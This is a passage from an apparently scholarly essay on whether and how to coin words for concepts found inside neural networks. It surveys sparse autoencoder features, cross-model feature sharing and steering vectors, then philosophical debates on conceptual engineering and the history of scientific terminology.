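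The size of the dictionary also affects which features there are to name. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training rewards using as few features as possible for each input.

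Leask and colleagues looked for both kinds of difference in GPT-2. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, and some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to see whether those directions were themselves combinations. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

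A feature that has parts can still have a name, as "Einstein" does. The lack of a unique dictionary is a more serious problem, because whether there is a "blue square" feature to name depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

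Two dictionaries can even reconstruct a model's activations nearly equally well with different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the reconstruction for Gemma-2-2B was very close to that of the full version. About 83% of the features had a recognisable counterpart, but only 29% passed the 0.7 threshold. With five million tokens, the figures were 67% and 2%.

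### Do different models have the same features?

A term that applies to only one network will become useless when the developer replaces that network. Several groups have therefore tried to build a common set of features for many models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation as separate dictionaries did on average. A description written for a feature in one model often worked in the others, and in one test a single description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features. The team could also connect new models without changing the dictionary, including one from a laboratory that had made none of the original four.

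This is the most encouraging evidence for features that persist across models, but the four models were explicitly trained to use the same features. Only about 17% of the shared descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to enter the main test of transfer. The features were also more similar in what activated them than in what they did. Scores for each feature's connection to the input and to the output had average correlations between models of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. A word for a shared feature might therefore describe which texts activate it in several models, but not what each model will do as a result.

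*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reports a result similar to the sentiment neuron. Kim and colleagues mapped the activations of four models into a common space and trained one simple classifier in that space to recognise sentiment. The classifier also worked on OLMo, a model they connected later. Given a positive and a negative text, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 86% to 96% for the original four. But they had first excluded models that were hard to align. In that screening, each model matched either at least 90% of test passages to the right counterpart or no more than 5%. They also trained the classifier on texts already sorted by sentiment. The result therefore shows that several models contain information about *our* concept of sentiment, but not that they share a concept of their own.

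A more ambitious idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models become more alike internally as they become more capable, because they are all converging on the same statistical model of reality. One way to test it is to take a text, find the *k* texts that each of two models places nearest to it, and calculate the overlap:

overlap = (number of neighbours in common) / *k*

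The average over many texts measures how similarly the models group things. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the evidence by correcting for chance similarity. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours after this correction, but the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items.

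Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the two sides applied different standards of sameness. If all the distances in one model are stretched but stay in the same order, every item keeps the same neighbours, though the distances no longer match. They also show that the correction itself can remove the trend in the stricter measures, so whether models converge on the whole arrangement remains open.

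Words probably need only the weaker kind of agreement. To use "dog" the same way, two people have to group roughly the same animals together, but they don't have to agree on how much a poodle differs from a wolfhound. But two models could group all the test items the same way and still track different properties. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the hypothesis and connects it to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a detector responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, its responses alone don't settle whether it represents horses and makes mistakes, or represents "horse or cow in the dark" and makes none. Finding a second detector with the same responses wouldn't settle it either.

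### Why a trained embedding is a poor standard

When researchers add a word to a model by neologism learning, they get an exact list of numbers, called an embedding. Matching embeddings are a poor test of whether two words express the same concept, because the test is too strict within one model and makes no sense between models.

Different numbers inside a model can serve the same function. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* reports that training sometimes made the new embeddings unusually long. The researchers tried adding a loss term that kept the length near 1, and with varied training sentences the shorter embeddings generally worked slightly better. The change in length is no reason to think that the concept changed.

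Soft prompts also consist of trained embeddings, and *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) notes that different random starts lead to different prompts. The researchers trained prompts to do a task well while staying close to the embeddings of some irrelevant text. With GPT-2 Large, these prompts were 91.9% accurate on average at judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without this restriction. Yet replacing each embedding with the nearest real word gave back the irrelevant text almost exactly. The nearest words to a trained embedding are therefore poor evidence of what it does. However, a single new word has less freedom than a long prompt, and the method worked much less well with prompts of only four tokens.

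Something similar happens with *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly *Jv*, where *v* is the vector and the matrix *J* describes how the output responds. If there is another vector *v*₀ that the rest of the model ignores, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

and the two vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and also compare vectors that they extracted by two methods. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the sentiment of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The algebra is more convincing than this experiment. If two nearly opposite vectors lead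 to similar texts, perhaps neither of them changes the text very much.

*Task Prompt Vectors* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It takes the difference between a trained prompt and its random starting point. For most of the tasks in the study, adding this difference to another random starting point also worked. The change that training makes may therefore be more stable than the resulting numbers, but it is still a change within one model.

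Embeddings can't be meaningfully compared between models, because each embedding works only in its own network and another network may use embeddings of a different length. The similarity between Gemma and Gemini was in the effect of the word "lack", which shortened both models' answers.

### How much variation can a word bear?

One could reply that words don't need to meet such a strict standard. People's concepts differ too, and Putnam can talk about elms without being able to recognise one. Hewitt and colleagues point out that words are useful partly because they leave out detail. Successful new words range from the fairly precise "doomscroll" to the vague "vibe".

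This is a good reply when the differences are small. In one of the matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before words such as "than", so one word would do for both. But another pair matches a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code, and a word covering both would be useless. People also keep their concepts aligned by correcting each other. If Putnam calls a beech an elm, a gardener can correct him and he will accept the correction. Separately trained networks have no such correction, so their concepts will diverge unless somebody compares them.

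The amount of variation that a term can bear depends on its use, but there is a minimum standard. Let *D(A, B)* be the share of test cases that *A* and *B* classify differently. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are two versions of a model concept and *H* is the closest concept that already has a word, then a new word needs

*D(M₁, M₂)* < *D(M₁, H)* and *D(M₁, M₂)* < *D(M₂, H)*

Suppose two versions of the sentiment network disagree with each other on 3 reviews in 100, and each disagrees with human readers on 15. "Brell" then marks a difference from sentiment that remains when the network is retrained. If the two versions also disagree with each other on 15, they share no concept for "brell" to name, and "sentiment, with errors" describes both just as well.

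The average can also hide the disagreements that matter. If the 3 disputed reviews are all sarcastic, and people wanted the word mainly to talk about how the network handles sarcasm, 3% is too much disagreement. A company that uses a network's output to reject job applicants would need closer agreement than a researcher looking for interesting cases.

### What a lasting term should name

A word for a feature is precise, and people who study a single network will need such words. But the word won't remain useful after that network is replaced unless researchers find the same feature in another one. So far, they have done this best by training models to share a dictionary of features.

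A word for a property in the world could last much longer, because it would not depend on any model. But someone has to identify the property first, and agreement between models is not enough to identify it. If nobody can describe a concept, there may be no evidence that it is a single property.

A pattern of behaviour is therefore the best thing for a new term to name. Researchers can publish clear examples, near misses and test questions so that anyone can check whether another model, or a person, shows the same pattern. The word should apply to the pattern wherever it occurs and not only to "what Gemma does", or its meaning will change whenever the developer updates Gemma. Whether two patterns count as the same will still depend on the tests, and a high score on one test is not enough, as the long description of the wrong-answer word showed.

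Such a term can later name a property. In 1982, doctors began using the name "AIDS" for a pattern of illnesses, a year before anyone isolated the virus that causes it. The name stayed in use after that discovery because it did not depend on any particular theory of the cause. A word for a model's behaviour could also stay in use if researchers later find out what the model is tracking, or if the feature they first noticed turns out to be an accident of one training run.

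## Can anyone decide what a word will mean?

A researcher who publishes clear examples, near misses and test questions for "brell" has settled how she will use the word, but other people may use it differently or ignore it. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting a community to adopt a proposed meaning the *implementation problem*. Cappelen's *Fixing Language* is pessimistic about it, arguing that conceptual engineers can propose meanings but that neither they nor anyone else can control what words mean.

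### Cappelen on lack of control

As Koch sets it out, Cappelen's argument starts from semantic externalism:

1. A word's meaning depends on its history since someone first introduced it, on experts, on patterns of use over time, and on what the world is like.
2. What speakers believe or want therefore has little effect. Everybody could believe that a word applies to something, want it to apply and be ready to apply it, and still be wrong.
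3. The factors that do settle meaning are too complex, messy and unstable for anyone to understand fully.
4. No person or group has much control over these factors, so even someone who understood them perfectly couldn't use them to change a meaning as planned.

If all this is right, meanings can still change, but nobody can plan the change. Cappelen takes his externalism from Putnam, Kripke and others without arguing for it. His example of failed control is the US courts' decision to count corporations as persons. He thinks the decision only made some people misinterpret sentences containing "person" and did not change what the word means.

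Cappelen still thinks people should keep trying. He points out that philosophers develop theories of justice without knowing how to make a society just. Koch replies that not having a method is different from knowing that no method can exist. Even John Rawls, whose theory of justice is idealised, tried to stay within what politics could realistically achieve.

Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter object to the claim that the workings of meaning are inscrutable. According to Cappelen, who answers them in a symposium on his book, they read the claim in two ways. On the strong reading, which they call Cluelessness, we know nothing about what our words stand for and can't trust our methods of finding out. They argue that moderate externalism doesn't imply this. Any one of our beliefs about salmon might be false, but it doesn't follow that they could all be false at once. If they could, it would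 be pointless to say that "salmon" stands for salmon, since we say such things to explain what people do and which uses are correct. The weak reading, Unknown Boundaries, is roughly that we can't tell exactly where a word stops applying. The Schroeters think this is too weak to matter to conceptual engineers.

Cappelen rejects both readings. He says we know perfectly well that "salmon" stands for all and only salmon, though he thinks a speaker could be wrong about everything else. For example, someone who overhears the name "Nancy" may take it for a person's name when it is the name of a mathematical object. He then bases the lack of control on three further assumptions:

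- Past events, such as the first use of a word, help to settle its meaning. Nobody can change them, and many are unknowable.
- The use of an English word consists of literally billions of speech events, which nobody controls.
- Even if we had all these facts, we wouldn't know how they add up to a meaning.

The Schroeters seem right that "inscrutable" is too strong, but Cappelen's argument doesn't require a claim that strong, since a person can know what "salmon" means without knowing how to make it mean trout.

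Cappelen's argument hardly applies to a newly coined word that nobody uses yet, though it becomes stronger as the word spreads. On the day a researcher announces "brell", the word's whole history is one document that anyone can read, and its pattern of use is a handful of sentences, most of them hers. We may still not know how such facts determine a meaning, but there are few of them and they all support the same one.

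Externalists also disagree about the role of experts. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that people can share a meaning without deferring to experts or to their community. If so, the public could use "brell" with its original meaning without treating the researcher as an authority, but she could not rely on her expertise to keep that meaning from changing.

### Deutsch's dilemma

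Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on externalism. He separates what a speaker intends to convey with a word (its speaker meaning) from what the word means in the shared language (its public meaning, which he calls semantic meaning). If a man announces that for the next minute he will use "dog" to mean cats, and then says "dogs purr", his listeners know what he is trying to tell them. But he is still speaking English, so his words are about dogs.

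Publishing the announcement and declaring it permanent might win followers, who might win more, but Deutsch thinks this would change only what certain groups intend by "dog" and cause some confusion. He accepts that public meanings change, since "meat" once meant food in general. But nobody knows how many people must use a word in a new way, how often or for how long, before its public meaning changes. Deutsch likewise argues that Haslanger's definition of "woman" may have changed what she and some of her readers intend by the word but not what it means in English.

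A speaker can decide the public meaning of a new word. In an example that Deutsch takes from the philosopher Jennifer Nado, someone stipulates that a "brollop" is a desk chair with five legs. Since "brollop" meant nothing before, the stipulation succeeds, and it is now true that brollops are chairs. People can also add a technical sense to an old word, as when a law counts people as "adults" from the age of 18. Deutsch finds nothing remarkable in either practice. Economists did the same with "gross domestic product", and philosophers have always introduced technical terms. The benefit is mostly convenience, though he allows for special cases such as "sexual harassment", a term that may have helped people to recognise a wrong.

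Conceptual engineers therefore face a dilemma. If they want to change the public meaning of existing words, they don't know how. If they only want to change what some speakers intend, or to introduce technical terms, they can succeed, but what they are doing is trivial.

The second half of the dilemma is good news for someone who wants a word for a model concept. By "trivial" Deutsch means that coining terms is not a new or powerful method of philosophy. He does not mean that the terms are useless, and he says that spotting a property worth naming can take real insight. A researcher who has found an important pattern in a model's behaviour can coin a useful word for it even though the method is old.

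But "brollop" is an unusually easy case, because Nado could say exactly what a brollop is. A new word starts out no more definite than the stipulation that introduces it. If the researcher can offer only examples of "brell", they may fit several meanings. And once thousands of people use "brell" in their own way, it is an existing word like "dog", and she has no more say over its meaning than anyone else.

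*There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering* argues that Deutsch overlooked a feasible and worthwhile option. Other philosophers have also tried to avoid the dilemma, some by arguing that people can change public meanings, and others by giving conceptual engineers a different aim.

### Slow control by many people

Koch thinks Cappelen asks for the wrong kind of control. He distinguishes four kinds, which the following examples illustrate.

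| | With a single action | With many actions over time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Typing a letter | Losing weight |
| A group | Electing a government | Reducing greenhouse gas emissions |

Koch argues that, even if externalism is true, we have the same *collective long-range control* over meanings that we have over the climate. No individual controls the climate and no group can fix it quickly, but people still reasonably try to limit global warming.

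Koch illustrates this by continuing Putnam's story about Twin Earth, where the rivers hold XYZ instead of H2O. Mary flies there in 1750, sees a lake and says "there is even water on this planet". This is false, because her word still stands for H2O. Other people from Earth follow, and they all drink XYZ, swim in it and call it "water". When Mary says in old age that there is so much water here, Koch thinks she is right, because the reference of her word has changed without anyone noticing.

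Kripke's account of names has trouble explaining this, because Mary always intended to use "water" as she had learned it. Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt have accounts that do better. For Evans, a name stands for the main source of the information that a speaker associates with it. Devitt adds that reference can be a matter of degree. If *a* is the amount of information that comes from the old substance and *b* the amount that comes from the new one, the word stands for the new substance to the degree

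*k* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

and for the old one to the degree 1 − *k*. Neither amount is easy to measure, but suppose that each year of Mary's life counts equally. After 20 years on Earth and 60 on Twin Earth, *k* is 60/80, or 0.75.

A community could bring about such a change on purpose. If the settlers discovered that the local liquid was XYZ, they could agree to keep calling it "water". Scientists would write about it under that name and doctors would tell patients to drink more of it, while people's memories of H2O faded. Eventually the word would stand for XYZ.

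The mechanism is plausible, but it shows only that a community can change a word's meaning if enough members act together, not how someone with a proposal could persuade them to. People trying to change a word also lack the date, ballot and count that voters have, so they can't tell how much progress they have made.

A coined term begins with *a* = 0, so its first users immediately settle what it refers to, but later users can also easily change it. Suppose researchers have published 200 passages in which "brell" concerns how a network sorts reviews, and newspapers then print 1,800 in which it concerns the moods of chatbots. If each passage counts equally, the share that follows the researchers' pattern falls from 1 to 0.1, a drop that would take billions of misuses in the case of "water".

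Koch also discusses a problem that affects coined terms more than old ones. Someone who points at an echidna and names its kind might be naming echidnas, mammals or vertebrates. Devitt and Kim Sterelny say that the description the speaker has in mind determines which. Koch uses this to explain how a word like "woman" could change its intension while applying to much the same people. The community would have to associate a different description with it. But someone who names a model concept she can't describe has no description to determine what she has named.

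### Meaning for a small audience

Mark Pinder thinks that engineers should aim at speaker meaning, which they can change. Koch and colleagues give his example of a soccer pundit who describes a type of fan who never plays but watches every match, knows all the figures and understands the finer points of the rules. The pundit calls such a fan a "statistician" and argues that most referees are statisticians, but that former players make better referees. Anyone who has been listening will understand this. Pinder concludes that the pundit has succeeded, and that we can see this without a theory of what settles meaning.

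Deutsch would call this success trivial, but the new use lets the pundit state a theory about referees briefly enough for people to discuss it. Many technical terms serve only that purpose. A research group can make "brell" work the same way by defining it at the start of each paper.

*Deciding What We Mean* (Peet 2023) argues that speaker meaning can't be the whole explanation. Theo, who confuses Denmark with Sweden, tells a friend that his favourite country was Denmark. He means Sweden, but he has said something false about Denmark. An announcement such as the pundit's can change what a person has actually said, as well as what she was trying to convey. Peet might announce that by "fish" he means creatures with fins that live in water, and then say that fish is the only seafood he enjoys. If he also enjoys hagfish, which have no fins, he has said something false, though the same sentence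 could have been true without the announcement.

On Peet's account, a word means, on a given occasion, whatever there is most reason to hold the speaker to. Expert opinion and common usage provide such reasons, but a clear announcement usually outweighs them, though not always. A speaker who says he will use a racial slur to mean "lazy people who don't pay taxes", and then looks at members of that race and says they don't belong in the country, has still said something racist, even if his audience accepts the redefinition. Announcements also lose their effect in other settings, where listeners have no reason to expect the special meaning and will assume the ordinary one.

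On this account, a coined term should keep the meaning it was given for longer than a redefined word does, because readers have no ordinary meaning of "brell" to assume. If a journalist uses the word without explaining it, the researcher's definition is the only one available, which is a reason to hold the journalist to it. This is no longer true once people start using the word in a second sense. Most readers will also never look up the definition, so they may misunderstand the article even if, on Peet's view, it is correct.

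### Does the real meaning matter?

Jared Riggs accepts, for the sake of argument, that externalists are right about public meaning, but he denies that conceptual engineers should care. As Koch and colleagues report, he imagines a version of the philosopher Richard Rorty who wants people to use "justified" for what they can defend to their peers, not for what correctly mirrors the world. Everyone agrees to use the word this way, and their theories improve as Rorty had hoped. Even if the word's meaning stayed the same, because of the structure of reality or the opinions of experts, Rorty would be satisfied, and Riggs thinks he would be right to be.

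Nado makes the same point about marriage. She imagines that the god of semantics reveals that the word "marriage" can only ever refer to the union of a man and a woman, because of how it came into the language. She thinks people who wanted everyone to classify same-sex couples as married would carry on as before.

Nado therefore proposes that conceptual engineers design *classification procedures*, which are shareable methods for sorting things. A definition of "planet", for instance, is a procedure for sorting objects in the sky, and a new definition is a different procedure. A precise enough procedure picks out a set of things in every possible situation, just as an intension does. But whether people follow it depends on their habits rather than on the hidden facts that worry Cappelen. Nado regards persuading people to adopt a procedure as advertising, a task for psychologists and sociologists.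 The philosopher Christian Nimtz replies that designers can't ignore that task, because a procedure is useful only if its intended users can understand it and are willing to apply it.

Ignoring public meaning may lead people who follow the engineers to say many false things. Henne, in *The Practical Implementation Challenge*, reports that Koch calls this linguistic confusion. In the case of marriage, Nado could reply that this kind of falsehood harms nobody and that what matters is how people treat the couples.

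The reply is much less convincing for a word that is supposed to name a discovery. Suppose everyone starts using "brell" for enthusiastic writing and finds it helpful, but the network is sorting reviews by something else. A researcher who wanted to talk about the network would not be satisfied, because she cares about what the word stands for, as a chemist does with the name of a compound.

Under Nado's theory, somebody also has to design a procedure for model concepts, and nobody can state one for the most interesting concepts. "Run the network and look at its output" is precise and easy to share, but people need the network to follow it, and it doesn't teach them to recognise new cases themselves.

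### Changing the rules for a word

Deutsch compares changing a word's public meaning by stipulation to turning water into wine. Henne thinks this looks miraculous only because Deutsch treats a word's meaning as separate from its use. On the view she prefers, *inferentialism*, meanings consist of the rules people follow when they draw conclusions and correct one another. If a biologist calls an animal a fish, others may conclude that it has gills, and they will object if she applies the word to a whale. When such rules change, the meaning changes too, because there is no further fact about what the word means. An individual can still make mistakes by breaking the community's rules.

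According to Guido Löhr, conceptual engineering targets commitments and entitlements. Someone who calls a cyberattack an act of war commits herself to treating it like other acts of war, and she may entitle a government to respond with force. Löhr and Sigurd Jorem also point out that an intension on its own is neither good nor bad. A word's consequences can be good or bad, so this approach explains why anyone would want to change a meaning.

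If inferentialism is true, the dilemma becomes the practical problem of getting people to follow a new rule. Many philosophers reject inferentialism, but they face the same problem, because on most theories a change in use is at least part of what changes a meaning.

Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, suggests learning from research on how social norms change. Words, like forks, are artefacts that people make for a purpose and that have proper and improper uses. People who misuse a word risk misunderstanding, embarrassing corrections or rejected papers. Thomasson draws on Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who hold that public argument, government orders and the example of trendsetters can change norms, provided the change is not too far from existing norms.

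That condition gives Thomasson a different explanation of Cappelen's example. Calling corporations "persons" departed too far from ordinary usage to change the everyday word, but it did create a legal term with real effects. She also contrasts two entries in the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. People say "clinical depression" when they mean the manual's definition because "depressed" already has an everyday sense, whereas "bipolar disorder" had no everyday sense to displace. So institutions can set the meaning of a new term more easily than that of an old one, at least where they have authority.

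Nimtz has turned this idea into a procedure. He uses Bicchieri's definition of a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe two things about those they look to in the matter: that these people follow the rule, and that they think others should too. Someone who wanted a rule for using "brell" to spread would have to:

1. Find a group that already leans towards the rule and that most speakers look to, or could come to look to, on such matters. The developers of widely used research software might be one.
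2. Persuade the members of this group that people ought to follow the rule.
3. Persuade most other speakers to take their lead from the group, and tell them what it does and thinks.
4. Persuade these speakers that the group has good reasons.

Most people then only have to believe that others have studied the case for "brell" and reached a reasonable view, which is much easier to achieve than getting them to study it themselves. Nimtz admits that the method won't work for a word such as "liberal", because political opponents do not look to the same people.

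Thomasson and Nimtz disagree about how much of language depends on such norms. Nimtz says he uses "circle" for circles because he knows this is correct, not because others expect it. But he uses "fish" the way he does because biologists use it that way. A term for a model concept is more like "fish" because few people will be able to check it themselves, so Nimtz's method should suit it.

The norm could spread the word without its meaning, and this weakness in the method is most serious for words nobody can define. Bicchieri's research has informed campaigns to get people to build and use latrines. Neighbours can see whether a family has a latrine, but they can't see what someone means by "brell", so a misuse may go unnoticed until a difficult case comes up.

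### Koslow's pessimism and Nimtz's reply

Allison Koslow doubts that engineers can achieve much, whatever theory of meaning is true. She treats words as competitors in a market and uses findings from linguistics to predict which will succeed. Four tendencies work against most proposals:

- Speakers avoid words that sound the same as others but differ in meaning. A redefined word is in this position as long as its old meaning survives.
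- If people still want to express the old meaning, they will find another word for it instead of giving it up.
- They avoid words that are offensive, awkward or distracting.
- They replace words that listeners find unclear, such as technical terms, with clearer ones.

She compares ambitious proposals to blueprints for an elegant bridge that nobody could build.

In 2024 Nimtz replied that Koslow describes how language changes when nobody intervenes. People learned to fly by studying how air behaves and building machines with fixed wings and engines, not by copying birds. Similarly, someone who considered only people's habits and addictions would have predicted that smokers would never stop smoking in pubs, but they stopped when the law added a new force. Conceptual engineers who establish a social norm also add a force, which Koslow leaves out of her prediction.

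Nimtz is right that an intervention could outweigh the ordinary pressures on language, so Koslow's four tendencies don't rule out success. But the ban on smoking was enforced with fines, and the use of a word rarely is, so his reply doesn't show that success is likely. Koslow's tendencies remain the best guide to what will happen when a campaign is weak, as it usually is for a technical term.

Some of the tendencies favour a coined term and others work against it. The coiner can choose a form that sounds like no other word and offends nobody, and she isn't taking a word away from anyone who still needs it. But a new word is as unclear as a word can be. In Koslow's market, there is also no demand for a word that expresses something people don't yet want to say. The public won't adopt "brell" unless the network's behaviour begins to affect them.

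Thomasson's account of "homophobic" shows how a coiner can make a new word clearer. In 1969 the psychologist George Weinberg built the term from parts people already understood. He used it for a heterosexual man's fear that others might think he was gay. The word caught on, but Weinberg didn't control its meaning. By 1971 another writer was using it for a type of personality with an aversion to homosexuality.

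### What training can do

Developers can control how a language model responds to a word, which nobody can do with the public. In neologism learning, they adjust a new word's embedding until the model responds as they want. They don't need the model's agreement, and every copy responds in the same way.

They can also change how a model uses old words. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir describe attempts to remove bias from language models as a tool for conceptual engineering. They focus mainly on *prototypes*, the typical examples that people or models associate with a word. The definition of "nurse" needs no repair, since it already includes men. But given a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, ChatGPT was more likely to take "she" to mean the nurse, even where this made no sense.

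The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers write rules, such as not to use stereotypes. People then rank the model's answers by how well they follow the rules, and a second model learns to predict these rankings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Rudolph and colleagues say this training does for a language model roughly what conceptual engineers hope to do for human speakers.

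The comparison reveals a gap in Cappelen's argument, because people can control a process that they find inscrutable. Nobody fully understands how a network's millions or billions of parameters produce its use of a word, so the process is inscrutable in much the way he says meaning is. Developers can still control the result, because they can measure it and make many small corrections. With a public language, people have no way to measure how millions of speakers use a word and to correct each of them. Schools, courts and editors correct some speakers, but only some of the time.

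Even this control is limited to one network at a time, and it covers only how a model uses a word, which may differ from what the word means. If developers trained a model to answer every question about "dogs" with facts about cats, "dog" would keep its meaning in English. On the view that models inherit the meanings of their words from people, the model's answers would be false statements about dogs.

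Training a model does not change what people think either, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They expect an indirect effect, because so many people now read text that models write. They base this on research into how people respond to ameliorated portrayals in the media, not on a test with language models. The effect could also be harmful. In one collection of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images raised the figure to 68%. Rudolph and colleagues add that prototypes may be easier to change than definitions, since externalist worries concern whatever settles a word's extension. They also warn that the few institutions able to train the largest models would hold this influence.

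A widely used chatbot may be the most powerful way to bring a coined term to the public. If it wrote "brell" in ordinary conversations, it could soon account for most of the uses people see, and people would pick up their typical examples from it. The developer would first have to train the model to write the word as well as respond to it. People would then have to work out the meaning from the chatbot's sentences, and nobody could adjust their understanding the way the developer adjusted the model's embedding. They would also use the word with one another, where nobody would be measuring the error.

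## What makes a coined term a good one?

People who coin a term can't control what it will come to mean, but they choose its first definition and its form. Scientists and philosophers have proposed rules for both choices since at least the nineteenth century. Some rules concern the concept, such as whether it deserves a word and how exactly to define it, while others concern only the name.

### Does the term help people state truths?

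In *Novum organon renovatum*, William Whewell (1858) drew maxims for the language of science from the history of botany, chemistry and other fields. His most important rule is that terms must let scientists state true general propositions simply and clearly. The naturalist Gmelin broke this rule when he classed the manatee with the walruses, and the siren, an eel-shaped amphibian, with the eels. The anatomist Georges Cuvier complained that this made it impossible to say anything general about the anatomy of either group.

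Whewell uses the same rule to decide whether a whale is a fish. When the subject is anatomy, he says it isn't one, because whales have warm blood and suckle their young. But he counts it as a fish in discussions of the whale fishery, because whales live in water and people catch them much as they catch fish.

Carnap made a similar demand of his explications. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for a concept that is meant to replace a vaguer one:

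1. *Similarity*: people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
3. *Fruitfulness*: it helps people state many general laws or, in logic, theorems.
4. *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap also used the example of fish. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which had included whales, with a narrower one because they could state more general truths about the narrower group.

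Fruitfulness is easy to apply to a model concept. The word *good*_M, which stands for what Gemma rates highly among its own answers, would be fruitful if it appeared in generalisations that held for new questions. One might be that refusals are usually less *good*_M than other answers. Similarity is harder to apply because a concept that people lack has no predecessor in their language. The best substitute is agreement with the model's behaviour, so a definition of *good*_M should match Gemma's ratings rather than the English word "good". If it also matched "good" closely, the new term would be unnecessary.

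Whewell also says people should not introduce terms, even neat ones, unless they need them to express a truth. In 1628 two astronomers renamed the planets after Adam, Moses and the patriarchs, and the signs of the zodiac after the apostles. The geologist Alexandre Brongniart later sorted rocks into nine classes with names such as "Terrains Yzemiens", and divided those classes into many more. Whewell thought geologists would hardly be willing to learn so many names at once, however much new truth came with them. A researcher who named every feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would have the same problem with far more names.

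It can also be too early to name something. Two physicists gave the names "leucocyclite" and "tesselite" to minerals whose optical properties differed from those of a known mineral, apophyllite. Whewell asked whether these differences marked separate species, and held that mineralogy could have no settled names until somebody answered such questions. It is likewise too early to name a feature that has turned up in only one training run. Writing about descriptive language in his history of science, Whewell compares an arbitrary scheme of names to a badly fitting garment that tears when we try to work in it.

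### How exact should the meaning be?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out an "ethics of terminology" in 1903. As Susan Haack explains in *The Meaning of Pragmatism*, he thought that research depends on cooperation, which requires a shared vocabulary. But research also needs complete freedom of thought, so researchers have to adopt the vocabulary because they see good reasons to, not because someone imposes it. Ideally, every new scientific concept would get a new word, or better still a family of related words, and each word would have a single exact meaning. Whoever introduces the concept has the right and the duty to name it. Peirce thought that anyone who then used the word in another sense wronged its creator and science.

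In the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, Peirce also imposed duties on himself. Before proposing a term, he would consider whether it fitted the concept perfectly and worked on every occasion, and whether it clashed with an existing term or might get in the way of a later one. After proposing it, he would consider himself almost as bound by it as if someone else had introduced it. Once others had accepted it, he would be more bound by it than anyone else.

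A term's meaning can grow as people make discoveries, which seems to conflict with giving it a single exact meaning. Peirce accepted this growth and asked only that people keep a term's "essence" unchanged, but Haack points out that he didn't explain what the essence is. Her example is DNA. In 1869 Friedrich Miescher named a substance he had found in cell nuclei "nuclein". Biologists later learned that it was an acid, and in 1944 they introduced the term "DNA". The double helix, discovered in 1953, is now part of the dictionary definition. Haack calls this kind of change enrichment and contrasts it with fragmentation, in which people use a word in so many ways that it conveys little or nothing.

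The meaning of a word for a model concept could be enriched or could fragment. If researchers discovered why Gemma tends to give refusals low ratings and added the explanation to the meaning of *good*_M, they would enrich it. If one paper used the word for "rated 4 or 5" and another for "polite", the meaning would fragment. Both changes are hard to detect unless somebody keeps a record of the earlier definition.

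A name can also seem more exact than it is. Whewell's example is "apple-green". Apples come in many greens, so the term describes a definite colour only after people have agreed on one shade. "What Gemma rates highly" has the same defect, because Gemma's ratings may depend on the model version, the wording of the request and chance.

### How general should it be, and for whom?

Hewitt and colleagues add that a coined term should be moderately abstract and close to what learners already grasp. They illustrate the need for moderate abstraction with two extremes. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around someone's table would almost never apply, while a listener learns very little from "thing" because it applies to everything. Similarly, a complete list of a network's computations is too detailed to help anyone understand the network. The statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces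 for a better position is true but too general to help anyone predict a particular move.

Information theory offers a rough way to express this. If a word applies to a share *p* of the cases under discussion, learning whether it applies to a given case provides on average

*H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is 0 for a word that applies to everything, 0.08 for one that applies to 1% of cases and 1 for one that applies to half of them. The measure ignores how much each case matters, since a word for a rare disease can be extremely useful.

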